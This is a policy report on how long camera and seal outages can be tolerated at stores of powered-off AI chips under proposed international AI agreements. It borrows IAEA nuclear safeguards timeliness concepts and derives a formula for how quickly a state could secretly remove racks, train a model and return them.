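# Maximum tolerable monitoring gaps for sealed storage of AI chips

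## Stored AI chips and what it means to lose sight of them

Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence would limit what countries can train by controlling the chips they train on. One way to control a chip is to switch it off and lock it in a room monitored with cameras, seals and sensors. Eventually, a power cut, a lost network connection or a broken camera will interrupt the monitoring. The maximum tolerable monitoring gap is the longest interruption that inspectors can accept before they must assume that somebody may have used the chips.

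Monitored storage of AI chips is still at the proposal stage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models when rival powers could sustain a pause in AI development. As of November 2026, the main example is still a scenario, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and inspectors later count chips and audit data centres. Evidence on monitoring gaps therefore has to come from neighbouring fields, especially nuclear inspection.

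### The hardware, and why store it

An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia designs most of them, and its H100 has become the usual standard for comparison. A server holds several accelerators along with ordinary processors, memory and network connections; the common H100 server holds eight. A rack is a tall cabinet that holds servers. Newer designs have started to combine the server and the rack. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, links 72 accelerators into a single machine that fills a rack.

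A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and the total number of FLOP measures how much computation a training run uses. An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to that of one H100, or 989 trillion operations per second at half precision (16-bit numbers).

Destroying the chips would permanently keep them out of a training run. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments destroyed both the existing chips and the industry that makes them. But the same chips run today's chatbots and other permitted services, and they doubt that the extra warning time is worth losing those services.

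Governments could instead leave the chips running and check what they run, but the tools for this are not ready. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reviewed monitoring features built into chips and monitoring devices attached to them, and concluded that a determined state could probably get around both until research advances considerably. Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop security features that can withstand a capable state. Until then, they see a choice between keeping inspectors permanently on site and keeping the chips off.

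Storing the chips preserves their value, and inspectors need only establish whether a chip has moved or drawn power, which is much easier than working out what it is computing. But anyone who controls the building can put the chips back into use. Scher and colleagues consider the objection that, as long as AI chips exist, there is too little time to stop a country that decides to cheat. They answer that strong verification, backed by the will to enforce, should be enough. That answer depends on how well the chips are monitored.

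### The November 2025 draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. Their draft agreement is the main worked-out proposal in this area. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) uses it as its reference text. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which the draft is the only one that consolidates chips into monitored facilities. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate inspections.

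The draft covers any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Two eight-chip H100 servers equal that threshold, and a third in the same building exceeds it. The definition doesn't require the chips to be switched on, so the agreement also covers a warehouse full of unplugged servers. Under Article V, broken and surplus chips count as working chips until inspectors certify their destruction.

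Article VII requires the owner to power off hardware when the technical body judges that its methods cannot rule out prohibited use. Inspectors or other approved means must then continually verify that the hardware stays off. The article does not specify where the hardware must be kept, which matters a good deal for how long a monitoring gap can be tolerated. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as a reliable last resort because an operator can cut power to a whole facility from a single point, but an operator can presumably restore power from there too. Racks stored somewhere with no heavy power supply or network have to be moved before anyone can use them.

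The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP, where post-training includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. It requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP. An appendix gives the time clusters of various sizes would take to reach 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP. The times for 10^23 FLOP, in the middle column below, follow by simple division.

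| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

These times cover only running the job, not moving racks or starting it. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs at twice its half-precision speed, so every entry would double at half precision. They also assume that the job achieves half of the chips' peak speed. Scher and colleagues call these settings realistic but optimistic.

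The post-training column matters more for storage than its place in the draft suggests. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, and many of them are free to download. Someone who took chips out of storage could post-train one of these models and break the agreement in a tenth of the time it would take with a new model.

The thresholds can also change. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. The draft lets the head of the technical body change the limits immediately, for up to thirty days, if waiting would create a security risk. Lower thresholds would shorten every time in the table.

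### Deadlines for people, none for cameras

The draft gives countries 120 days to move covered clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them, though according to the appendix on locating chips, the smallest clusters are expected to take two years. Countries must update the register at least every 90 days. A planned transfer of chips requires 14 days' notice and approval, while an emergency transfer requires only notice as soon as practicable. As an example of what "accessible" might mean, the draft suggests that inspectors could reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If the governing council calls a challenge inspection, meaning one at a site under suspicion, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. A country that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.

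No article in the draft limits how long monitoring may be out. The draft uses the words "continuous" and "continually", which, read literally, would make even a momentary camera outage a breach. That would be unworkable for any inspectorate. The draft does leave verification methods to the technical body, so that body could later set a time limit in its rules.

As far as the published comparison shows, the other proposals do not limit monitoring outages either. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in all eight proposals into categories, including on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and challenge inspections, and no category deals with outages. Each category covers many individual measures, however, so a proposal could still contain a limit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the basic method as locating the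 chips once and then keeping them monitored, with security cameras as the low-tech option. MIRI's *Summary* of that work adds that inspectors could count chips, check them for tampering and set up cameras almost immediately with current technology, but it gives no figure for how long the cameras may fail.

The closest thing to rules for a chip store is a sketch in an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). It describes how inspectors could keep account of AI chips with methods already used in nuclear arms control, and Baker labels it an illustration rather than a recommendation. Under the sketch, data-centre chips may be only at production sites, data centres, storage facilities and sites that destroy chips, or in transit between them. Transit must be "time-limited", but Baker does not specify a limit.

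This scheme uses video surveillance and random checks to monitor stored chips. An inspector picks serial numbers from the declared list, and the operator must produce those chips for the inspector to confirm. An operator could evade this check by claiming that the chips had just shipped, so Baker suggests a minimum period for which a facility must hold chips before shipping them. Cameras and satellite trackers would follow the chips in transit, and checks on arrival would reveal whether any had gone missing. Baker also suggests requiring chips to be stored before destruction until they are useless or obsolete, so that faking their destruction would bring little benefit.

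Like the draft, the scheme sets no limit on outages, which may have seemed harmless given its assumptions. For rough cost estimates, Baker supposes that a serious violation takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips a whole year. A week-long camera outage would then be a minor problem, because the next random check would find the chips missing. But by the 2025 draft's arithmetic, 10,000 chips could break its ban on new training in a little over a day. How long a gap inspectors can tolerate depends heavily on which of these counts as the violation.

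### Continuity of knowledge, and ways to lose it

Inspectors cannot recount everything every day, so they verify a set of items once and then keep that result valid, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long done with nuclear material. They do this with physical barriers, seals, cameras and sensors, which they call containment and surveillance. According to Baker, if the containers and cameras indicate that nobody had access to the material during some period, the count from the start of the period still holds at the end. This allows for fewer inspections. Scher and colleagues quote figures that put the IAEA's equipment at over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals.

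These devices protect continuity of knowledge, which is an unbroken record showing that nobody has moved, swapped or altered items that inspectors have already verified. A custody break is a finding that the record is no longer sufficient, so inspectors cannot rely on their earlier checks and must verify the items again. Because someone has to make that finding, a camera can be out for a while without causing a custody break.

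A monitoring gap is any period for which inspectors lack a trustworthy record of what happened to the chips. In a transmission gap, the record exists but has not yet reached the inspectors. For example, a storm might cut the data link from a store for three days while the cameras keep recording to protected memory inside their housings. Inspectors can recover those pictures later and see everything that happened. In an observation gap, no record is made. If the storm also cut the power and the batteries ran flat at two in the morning, the cameras would record nothing until they restarted at nine, and inspectors could never recover those seven hours.

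When a site goes silent, remote inspectors can't tell whether its monitoring equipment is still recording. They find out only when they try to recover the equipment's memory, so a prudent inspectorate would count the silence as a possible observation gap from the first minute and revise the count afterwards.

Suppose an inspector on a routine visit finds the seal on a storage-room door cut. Someone could have gone in, but a simple seal doesn't record when. If the cameras ran the whole time, their footage can show what happened, and there may be no observation gap. Without cameras, the gap starts when someone last saw the seal intact, which could be months earlier.

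### How long is too long

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) offers a general standard that cheating should be detected before the state gains any meaningful unauthorised advantage. With stored chips, that advantage would come from removing racks, installing them elsewhere, running a job and returning them to storage. Inspectors should therefore declare a custody break once an observation gap is long enough for this prohibited round trip.

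Stored chips are hard to account for because they can be removed, used and returned. Chips used for a week to train a forbidden model can go back into their racks with the right serial numbers, while the model is taken away as a file. A recount after the gap would find every chip present but would not show that any had been used. After a long enough gap, inspectors would have to look for evidence outside the store, such as electricity records or staff interviews.

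The number of chips out of sight matters as much as how long they are out of sight. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training, which spreads one job over several sites, could let groups of around 5,000 chips work together on a large training run. Three stores that lose monitoring in the same week may therefore amount to one large gap, even if each outage looks tolerable alone.

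Gan's model gives a reason to expect that any limit on monitoring gaps will become too long over time. Computing capacity keeps growing during a pause, so a secret advance brings results sooner and the other side has less time to respond. In the worked example, a follower six months behind a halted leader needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but 5.74 months two years later. The inputs are illustrative and the model concerns national programmes rather than a single storeroom, but the same trend applies, so a gap that was harmless in the first year of an agreement may not be harmless in the third.

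The limit should also be no shorter than the time inspectors need to reach the site, unless some of them live there. If they need 12 hours to get from the airport to the door, a six-hour limit would oblige them to declare a custody break before anyone could arrive to inspect.

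## IAEA time limits and what they were built to do

Since the 1970s the IAEA has aimed to detect the diversion of nuclear material within one month, three months or one year, depending on the material. These targets are the closest precedent for a limit on monitoring gaps, and the reasoning behind them is useful for chip storage. But negotiators would be mistaken to copy one of the targets to save time, because they were designed for a different problem.

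Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections under a standard agreement. Its objective is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use to make weapons, or for purposes unknown. The agreement put no numbers on "timely" or "significant" (Cochran 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). A panel of outside experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, was asked to set them and proposed figures in 1977.

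### From kilograms to inspection dates

The IAEA starts with the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material for which nobody can rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20 percent is the isotope uranium-235, it is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA (2022) still uses both figures in its current safeguards glossary. They include an allowance for material lost in manufacturing, so they differ from a critical mass, the minimum amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

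The next step is to estimate the conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. This depends on the starting material. Plutonium metal needs only casting and machining. If the plutonium is in irradiated fuel, which has been inside a reactor, the country must first separate it chemically from intensely radioactive waste. Low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel for power reactors, needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb.

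| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| Unirradiated compounds of either, such as plutonium oxide | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Either material in irradiated fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

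The conversion times rest on pessimistic assumptions, all of which shorten the estimate. The IAEA assumes that the country already has every plant it needs, has tested the process on dummy parts made from a substitute material, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. It also leaves out the time to transport the material to the plant and assemble the weapon afterwards.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) defined detection time as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its detection. It was supposed to roughly match the conversion time. The timeliness detection goals in the last column are the IAEA's targets for each category of material. Inspectors planned their visits around these targets, so they would check a store of separated plutonium about once a month but could leave a store of fresh low-enriched fuel for a year.

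These visits are meant to catch an abrupt diversion, in which a country removes a significant quantity at once. A country could also take a few grams at a time, which the IAEA looks for by comparing the operator's books with a full stocktake, usually once a year. Heinonen (2017), a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, notes that in practice the agency gives the yearly test of quantity more weight than the test of timeliness when it evaluates a facility.

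Meeting a goal does not guarantee detection. Inspectors usually measure a sample of the items in a store, and the IAEA sets the sample size to give a 20, 50 or 90 percent chance of finding a diversion, with the highest chance for the most dangerous material. Under a one-month goal, inspectors therefore check every month, with a stated chance of noticing a diversion.

### What the State-level concept changed

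Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) divide the history of safeguards into three approaches. Originally, the IAEA looked at each facility separately. Around 2000 it developed "integrated safeguards", which combined its older inspection powers with newer ones. In 2004 it introduced the State-level concept, under which it considers a country's nuclear activities as a whole.

The facility approach relied on the Safeguards Criteria, a list of inspection activities for every type of plant and material. The Criteria, which included the three timeliness goals, applied regardless of the country, on the premise that any country might have the means to convert diverted material. In the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the Director General conceded that the agency had come to focus on completing the listed activities rather than on what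 they were supposed to achieve.

Under the State-level concept, analysts begin with the routes a particular country could take to obtain one significant quantity in metal form. For example, it could divert spent fuel from a reactor, secretly separate the plutonium at a declared site and turn it into metal at a hidden one. The IAEA sets an objective for detecting each step and uses these objectives to decide how often to inspect. Two countries with identical stores of plutonium may therefore get different numbers of inspections.

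The old goals remained. In countries where the IAEA has not yet concluded that all nuclear material is in peaceful use, the 2014 plan kept activities from the Criteria as the main basis for inspecting declared sites. Where it has reached that conclusion, it can inspect less often. By 2014 it had approaches of this kind in place for 53 countries. The 2001 glossary had already allowed longer time goals for countries where the IAEA had reached that conclusion.

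The relaxation follows from the assumptions behind the conversion times. If a country has no secret plants, it must build one before it can convert anything. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimate that a crude plant for separating plutonium could start up four to six months after construction began. Adding that to the conversion time would make a one-month goal look very strict.

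The IAEA's 2022 glossary reflects this change. Its section on safeguards concepts no longer has an entry for the timeliness detection goals, although an entry on inspection frequency still refers to them. The glossary now defines detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on one of the routes, and the agency uses this estimate to plan how often to inspect. The glossary keeps the table of conversion times but no longer includes the instruction to match detection time to conversion time. The timeliness goals now seem to work as a default that the IAEA can adjust for each country.

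Outsiders cannot easily tell how often the IAEA meets its timeliness goals. The Washington research institute FDD (2017) reported that the agency's internal guidelines for integrated safeguards still required minimum timeliness goals, but that its annual safeguards report had stopped showing whether inspectors met them.

In *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) doubt that the relaxation is safe. It works only if the IAEA can find every secret plant in a country and the country cannot send the material abroad for processing, and they consider both assumptions questionable.

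The same doubts apply with more force to chips. To justify a longer limit on monitoring gaps, inspectors would need to be confident that no unmonitored building within reach could power and connect the stored racks. But under most proposals, ordinary data centres would keep running permitted services, and one of them might have spare capacity. A chip agreement would do better to start from the IAEA's stricter assumption that the receiving site exists and its operators have rehearsed.

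### A one-month goal for a ten-day job

As the table above shows, a country could turn plutonium metal into weapon parts in 7 to 10 days, yet the IAEA's goal is to detect the diversion within one month. If inspectors visit a store every 30 days and the country removes the metal just after they leave, the parts would be ready about three weeks before the next visit.

Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, finds this puzzling. He accepts the conversion time and supports it with a case from 1945. He estimates that Oak Ridge had not produced enough enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb before about 14 July. The metal took around two days to reach Los Alamos, and the last finished parts flew out of Albuquerque on the morning of 26 July. Los Alamos must therefore have made the last parts in nine days or less, using 1945 methods. Cochran recommends setting each goal at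 the lower end of the range of conversion times, which for metal would mean about a week. He adds that inspections were less frequent than even the existing goals required, because of limited resources and resistance from member countries.

The IAEA does not appear to have answered this criticism directly. The closest thing to a reply is Cochran's own account that in 1977 the expert group offered its figures as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections. The IAEA accepted them on those terms, so a goal longer than the conversion time does not break any rule. The standard agreement also requires the agency to keep routine inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards.

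A defender could add that the conversion times assume a country has prepared everything in advance, and that metal is not the usual case. Kuperman and colleagues note that plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel typically hold it as oxides and other chemical mixtures. Converting these takes one to three weeks, which is still less than a month, so the mismatch is smaller but remains.

Practical limits appear to have shaped other IAEA standards. The expert group recommended at least a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity. Kuperman and colleagues report that the IAEA acknowledged it couldn't achieve this at large plants and adopted a weaker standard based on what its instruments could measure. In their example, a plant processes 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year with a measurement uncertainty of one percent. The smallest loss inspectors could expect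 to detect from its accounts would be 246 kg of plutonium, or more than 30 significant quantities.

A chip inspectorate could easily let its budget determine its time limit in the same way. If it can afford one visit a month, a one-month limit will look reasonable to the people who approve the budget, regardless of how much training could be done in a month. It would be safer to work out the limit first from how long a violation would take, and to say openly if the inspectorate cannot meet it.

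Cochran's more serious objection is that both the conversion time and the one-month goal are too short to leave time for diplomacy. Even if inspectors discovered on the first day that metal had been diverted, a week or so would not be enough for the IAEA's staff to report to its board, for the board to report to the UN Security Council and for diplomats to apply pressure. He concludes that countries without nuclear weapons should not hold a significant quantity of the metal. The equivalent for chips would be to destroy them, which most proposals try to avoid. A milder remedy is to make the cheater's job take longer, for instance by storing racks far from any building that could power them.

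### Putting chips in place of plutonium

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools. For example, nuclear operators must submit an itemised list of all the material at a facility. Krawec's counterpart is a confidential inventory of the hardware in a data centre, including chips, memory and networking equipment. She rates its feasibility as low for now because it needs a central body with the power to demand the inventories.

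The IAEA's time concepts also have rough counterparts, but each differs in some way that affects the limit.

| Nuclear concept | Nearest equivalent for stored chips | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | Enough chips to run a prohibited job | Fewer chips can do the same job if they have longer |
| Conversion time | Time to move and install racks and run the job | Moving and installing racks is part of the job, whereas the IAEA leaves transport out |
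| Detection time | Time until inspectors learn that somebody used the chips | A recount may never reveal it |
| Timeliness detection goal | Longest interval between recounts | It does not limit camera outages |
| Protracted diversion | Many short periods of use | The chips can return after each one |

The significant quantity is the hardest IAEA concept to apply to AI chips. A bomb-maker with 2 kg of plutonium cannot make up for the shortage by waiting, but a developer with fewer chips can run them for longer. By the arithmetic of the 2025 draft agreement, 1,000 H100s can do as much computation in 12 days as 10,000 can in a little over one. The natural unit is therefore the chip-day (chips multiplied by days), and the draft's limit on new training comes to roughly 12,000 chip-days. Because no number of chips is significant by itself, the tolerable gap has to depend on how many are in the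 store.

Enriching uranium and training a model both take less work from a partly finished starting point. Cochran calculates that producing a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium takes about 5,400 units of enrichment work from natural uranium, but about 900 from fresh reactor fuel if more waste is accepted. Post-training a downloaded model breaks the draft agreement with a tenth of the computation that a new model would take. The IAEA gives each nuclear material its own conversion time, since inspectors can measure what is in the store. The same rack of chips can train a new model or modify an old one, and inspecting it doesn't show which it will do, so a cautious inspectorate would have to plan for the faster job.

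Leaving out transport could also shorten the limit by a larger proportion for chips than for uranium. The uranium that went from Oak Ridge to Los Alamos spent about two days on the road and railway, compared with a week or more in the workshop. A large cluster might finish its job in a day, so removing and installing the racks could take most of the time. An inspectorate could still ignore transport to be careful, as the IAEA does, but the limit might then be so short that every minor fault would exceed it.

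Chips have one advantage over plutonium, which is that a missing chip would be far easier to prove than a missing kilogram. Plutonium in a processing plant sticks to pipes and ends up in scrap, so the records never quite match the stocktake, and inspectors must decide whether a shortfall is theft or residue. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, and the IAEA already treats stores of countable items differently from plants that handle loose material. In an item store, the difference between the records and the stocktake should be zero, and anything else calls for an investigation.

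### When a camera fails at a nuclear store

The goals determine how often inspectors check the material. They don't limit how long a camera may be out of service, and the IAEA could manage without such a limit because of how it deals with camera failures.

If the cameras in a plutonium store fail for three weeks, inspectors lose continuity of knowledge and have to count the containers, check the seals and measure a sample of the contents. If all the plutonium is there, nobody has made a bomb from it, because the bomb would contain the plutonium. This is true whether the cameras were off for three days or three months. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA therefore treats a camera or seal anomaly as something that verifying the material ultimately resolves.

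A long outage could still let a theft go undetected for too long: if the metal left on the first day, a check after three weeks would come too late to stop a country that needs ten days. But the timeliness goals already cover that risk by requiring regular checks, whether or not the cameras work.

Now suppose the store holds 10,000 H100s. Inspectors return after the same three weeks and find every serial number in place. This shows that nobody kept the chips, but such a cluster could exceed the draft's limit on new training in a small fraction of that time. The recount can't rule out that someone removed the chips, used them and returned them, so the length of the outage becomes the main evidence.

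For material that is difficult to verify, the IAEA normally applies two containment or surveillance measures together, such as a camera and a seal, so that it has less need to re-verify the material if one of them fails. Stored chips resemble this kind of material more than they resemble an accessible plutonium store, because verifying that nobody has used them is difficult, even though counting them is easy. There is therefore a good case for using two measures on stored chips as well.

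Remote monitoring also helps, because inspectors learn about a fault sooner. The IAEA began using it in 1999 and by the end of 2013 had 278 systems sending data from 123 facilities in 22 countries. These systems can also report on the condition of the equipment.

### Borrowing, misuse and the evidence left behind

The IAEA's 2022 glossary lists "borrowing" as a concealment method. A country replaces diverted material with material from another facility for the duration of an inspection. For instance, a fuel plant missing some of its plutonium could bring in the same amount from a second plant before the inspectors arrive and send it back before they reach the second plant, so that they count the same plutonium twice.

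The IAEA responds by inspecting both plants at once or within a short time of each other. At fuel fabrication plants, it can instead make random visits at short notice. Operators there submit operating data to an electronic "mailbox" in near real time, so inspectors can compare the data with what they find. Both methods work because a country that borrows material to hide a shortage still has less plutonium than it declared, and a simultaneous count will show this.

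Chip owners could also borrow in this sense, by selling some stored chips and filling the empty slots with chips from another data centre on inspection days. Checking serial numbers would make that harder. The same glossary entry mentions dummy fuel assemblies, and the equivalent for chips would be a rack of broken or fake ones.

A round trip, by contrast, leaves no shortage. Once the racks had returned, inspectors could count every chip in the country at the same moment and find none missing. Such a count would reveal the trip only while the racks were away, and only if the site using them was not counted as a legitimate one.

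Misuse is a better nuclear comparison. In the IAEA's example, the operator of a reactor under safeguards secretly inserts uranium targets, irradiates them to produce plutonium and removes them. The reactor stays in place, and a count of its declared fuel would show nothing missing. An undeclared product leaves the site, much as a trained model would leave as a file. The comparison is imperfect because the plutonium still needs processing in a specialised plant, whereas a model file can be copied as soon as training ends.

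For events of this kind, the IAEA considers how long the evidence lasts. The chance of detecting misuse depends on how often inspectors look, how long the traces remain and how likely the inspectors are to recognise them. Diverted plutonium stays missing, so a later count can still find the loss, but if racks are removed for two days and then returned, a count can find them missing only during those two days. If inspectors make one visit at a random time in a 30-day month, they have about a 7 percent chance of arriving while the racks are out. Weekly visits would raise that to about 29 percent, which is still a low chance for an agreement to depend on.

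The alternative is to make the evidence last longer. A broken seal on a storage-room door would still be broken when the inspectors came back, even if the racks had returned weeks earlier. Inspectors apply this idea more thoroughly at uranium enrichment plants, where some particles almost always escape and remain after the product has gone. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller's assessment that confidence in detecting secret production of highly enriched uranium at declared plants improved dramatically after 1995, when inspectors began to collect and analyse particles from surfaces near the machines.

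Chips do not shed anything comparable when they train a model. A counter inside each chip could record its hours of use, and inspectors could read it after a gap. But Baker and colleagues found that monitoring features built into chips are probably not yet secure against a determined state. Until somebody builds a counter that is secure, inspectors at a chip store will have to rely much more on the length of the gap than inspectors at a plutonium store do.

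## A formula for the longest tolerable gap

Inspectors can judge a monitoring gap by its length only if they know how quickly a country could complete a prohibited round trip. The literature on AI agreements does not seem to contain such an estimate, so the formula below is an original calculation. Its inputs are assumptions, which the next section compares with measured times.

### Handling time against training time

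Suppose a country moves N racks from a store to another building. Some of the work takes a fixed time t0, regardless of the number of racks. This includes getting past the locks, driving there and back, and loading the software and data.

Each rack also adds some handling time, h, which covers loading it onto a lorry, unloading and connecting it at the other end, and later doing all of this in reverse. This time reflects the pace of the whole operation, not of one crew. If four crews work on separate racks at the same time and each rack takes four hours, the operation gets through one rack an hour, so h is one hour.

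The rest is training. If the job takes C FLOP and each rack delivers p useful FLOP per second, N racks need C/(pN) seconds. The useful speed is the rack's peak speed multiplied by its utilisation, which is the share of that peak a real training job achieves. The whole round trip then takes

T = t0 + hN + C/(pN)

The last term is standard. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses the same relation in reverse to find the smallest number of chips a rule-breaker would need to finish a job in a given time.

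Taking more racks shortens the training but lengthens the handling. The total is lowest when one more rack would add as much handling time as it saved in training, which happens when h = C/(pN²). Solving for N gives the cheater's best number of racks:

N = √(C/(ph))

At that number, handling and training take equally long, and the round trip takes

T = t0 + 2√(Ch/p)

As an example, assume a rack with the capacity of 180 H100s, roughly that of a GB200 NVL72, running at 40 percent utilisation. It delivers about 7.1 × 10^16 useful FLOP per second. One such rack would take about 3,900 hours, or 163 days, to reach 10^24 FLOP, the draft agreement's limit on new training. The table shows how this time, excluding t0, falls as racks are added.

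| Racks taken | Handling at 1 hour per rack | Training | Total | Total at 6 minutes per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 hours | 390 hours | 400 hours | 391 hours |
| 20 | 20 hours | 195 hours | 215 hours | 197 hours |
| 62 | 62 hours | 63 hours | 125 hours | 69 hours |
| 200 | 200 hours | 20 hours | 220 hours | 40 hours |
| 500 | 500 hours | 8 hours | 508 hours | 58 hours |

If each rack takes an hour to handle, the cheater does best with about 62 racks and needs about 5.2 days plus t0. If each takes six minutes, the cheater does best with about 200 racks and needs about 40 hours. For 10^23 FLOP, the limit on post-training, the cheater needs about 40 hours with 20 racks at an hour per rack, or 12.5 hours with 62 racks at six minutes per rack.

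The square root makes the formula fairly insensitive to errors in its inputs. If inspectors overestimate the handling time by a factor of four, their limit is only twice as long as it should be. But the cheater has some leeway too, because taking half or double the best number of racks lengthens the trip by only 25 percent, not counting t0.

Some of these assumptions make cheating look slower than it could be. The draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a job in 8-bit arithmetic reaches the limits sooner. With the draft's settings of 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation, each rack would be two and a half times as fast, and the 5.2 days would become 3.3. If the parties also cut the training limit by a factor of three each year to keep up with better algorithms, the original 5.2 days would fall to 3.0 after one year and 1.7 after two, even without the faster racks.

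### Small stores, linked outages and early starts

If a store holds fewer racks than the cheater would like, the cheater's best option is to take all of them, and training then takes up most of the trip. With ten racks, a round trip for 10^24 FLOP takes about 17 days at an hour of handling per rack. Cutting the handling to six minutes per rack saves only nine hours. Inspectors gain little by making the racks harder to move at a store this small, because the shortage of chips already makes the trip long.

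If the pace of handling stays the same, racks beyond the best number do not shorten the trip in a large store. In practice the pace may rise, since a bigger building probably has more loading doors and room for more crews. With ten times as many crews working at once, h would fall to a tenth and the shortest trip to about a third.

When several stores lose monitoring together, the tolerable gap shrinks. For example, four stores might each hold 32 racks and be able to handle one rack an hour. If only one loses monitoring, a trip for 10^24 FLOP takes at least 6.4 days. If all four lose it together, racks can leave four times as fast, and the minimum falls to 2.6 days, provided the receiving building can handle racks at that rate.

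The formula also assumes that no rack starts work until the last one is in place. A quicker cheater would start each rack on arrival and run it until its turn to go back. If half the handling is on the way out and half on the way back, each rack loses half the total handling time, so the middle term becomes hN/2. The shortest trip becomes t0 + √(2Ch/p), which cuts the part that depends on handling and training by 29 percent. In the one-hour example, that part falls from 5.2 days to 3.7, and the best number of racks rises to 88.

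Real training would grow and shrink less smoothly than this. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) points out that no training step finishes until the slowest chip does, so one badly installed rack can delay all the others. Operators would also have to divide the work again whenever racks were added or removed. The true figure is probably between 3.7 and 5.2 days, and a cautious inspectorate would use 3.7.

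### What a recount can find

Racks that leave the store during a gap may stay away or come back. Call the first case theft and the second borrowing, even if the country owns the chips. (This differs from the IAEA's "borrowing", which hides a shortage.)

A recount is very good at finding theft. Suppose a store should hold 200 racks and 62 are missing. Inspectors who ask to see ten racks, chosen at random, have about a 98 percent chance of choosing at least one that is missing. They also need to check that the racks they see are real. Baker suggests examining the sampled chips for tampering, which should also expose a cabinet full of fakes. A long gap delays the discovery of a theft but doesn't affect whether a recount finds it.

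Once borrowed chips have been returned, even a check of all 200 racks would find nothing wrong. Scher and Thiergart recognise that routine inspections may be too infrequent to detect chips being moved and used. They propose continuous monitoring, but that doesn't settle what to do when the cameras fail.

One option is to ask for racks during the gap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a similar check for exported chips. The US export-control agency would pick serial numbers at random, and the owners would have to send in those chips within, say, 24 to 48 hours. Owners would use an established carrier such as FedEx, which makes it harder to ship a chip from somewhere it should not be. If an owner didn't send a chip, an investigation or inspection would follow.

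This should work well against smuggling, because a smuggled chip stays away. It works less well against borrowing, since a 40-hour round trip could begin and end inside a 48-hour deadline. A chip store could set a much shorter deadline, such as a live video of five random racks within an hour of the inspectors' request, because the racks are supposed to be in the building already. If 62 of 200 racks were out, the request would have about an 85 percent chance of including at least one missing rack. But the operator might fake the video, and the check is impossible if the outage has cut off all communication.

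Another option is Shavit's scheme, in which each chip occasionally logs a fingerprint of the model it is training, and inspectors later read the logs of a random sample of chips. The chance that one sampled chip exposes a prohibited run is the share of all chips that took part, multiplied by the chance that a participating chip kept a fingerprint. If 62 of 200 racks took part and a tenth of their chips kept one, inspectors would need to sample about 75 chips for a 90 percent chance of finding the run. A longer gap would require a larger sample, because the borrower could spread the run over more time and use fewer racks. If only ten racks took part, inspectors would need to sample about 460 chips.

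Such logs are harder to use with stored chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that many protective mechanisms are electronic and need power, perhaps even during shipment. A chip used for training has power, so it could write to its log. But someone could tamper with the logging circuit while the chip is stored without power, and a sensor to detect this would need a battery. The battery would have to last for the whole storage period, or inspectors would have to replace it.

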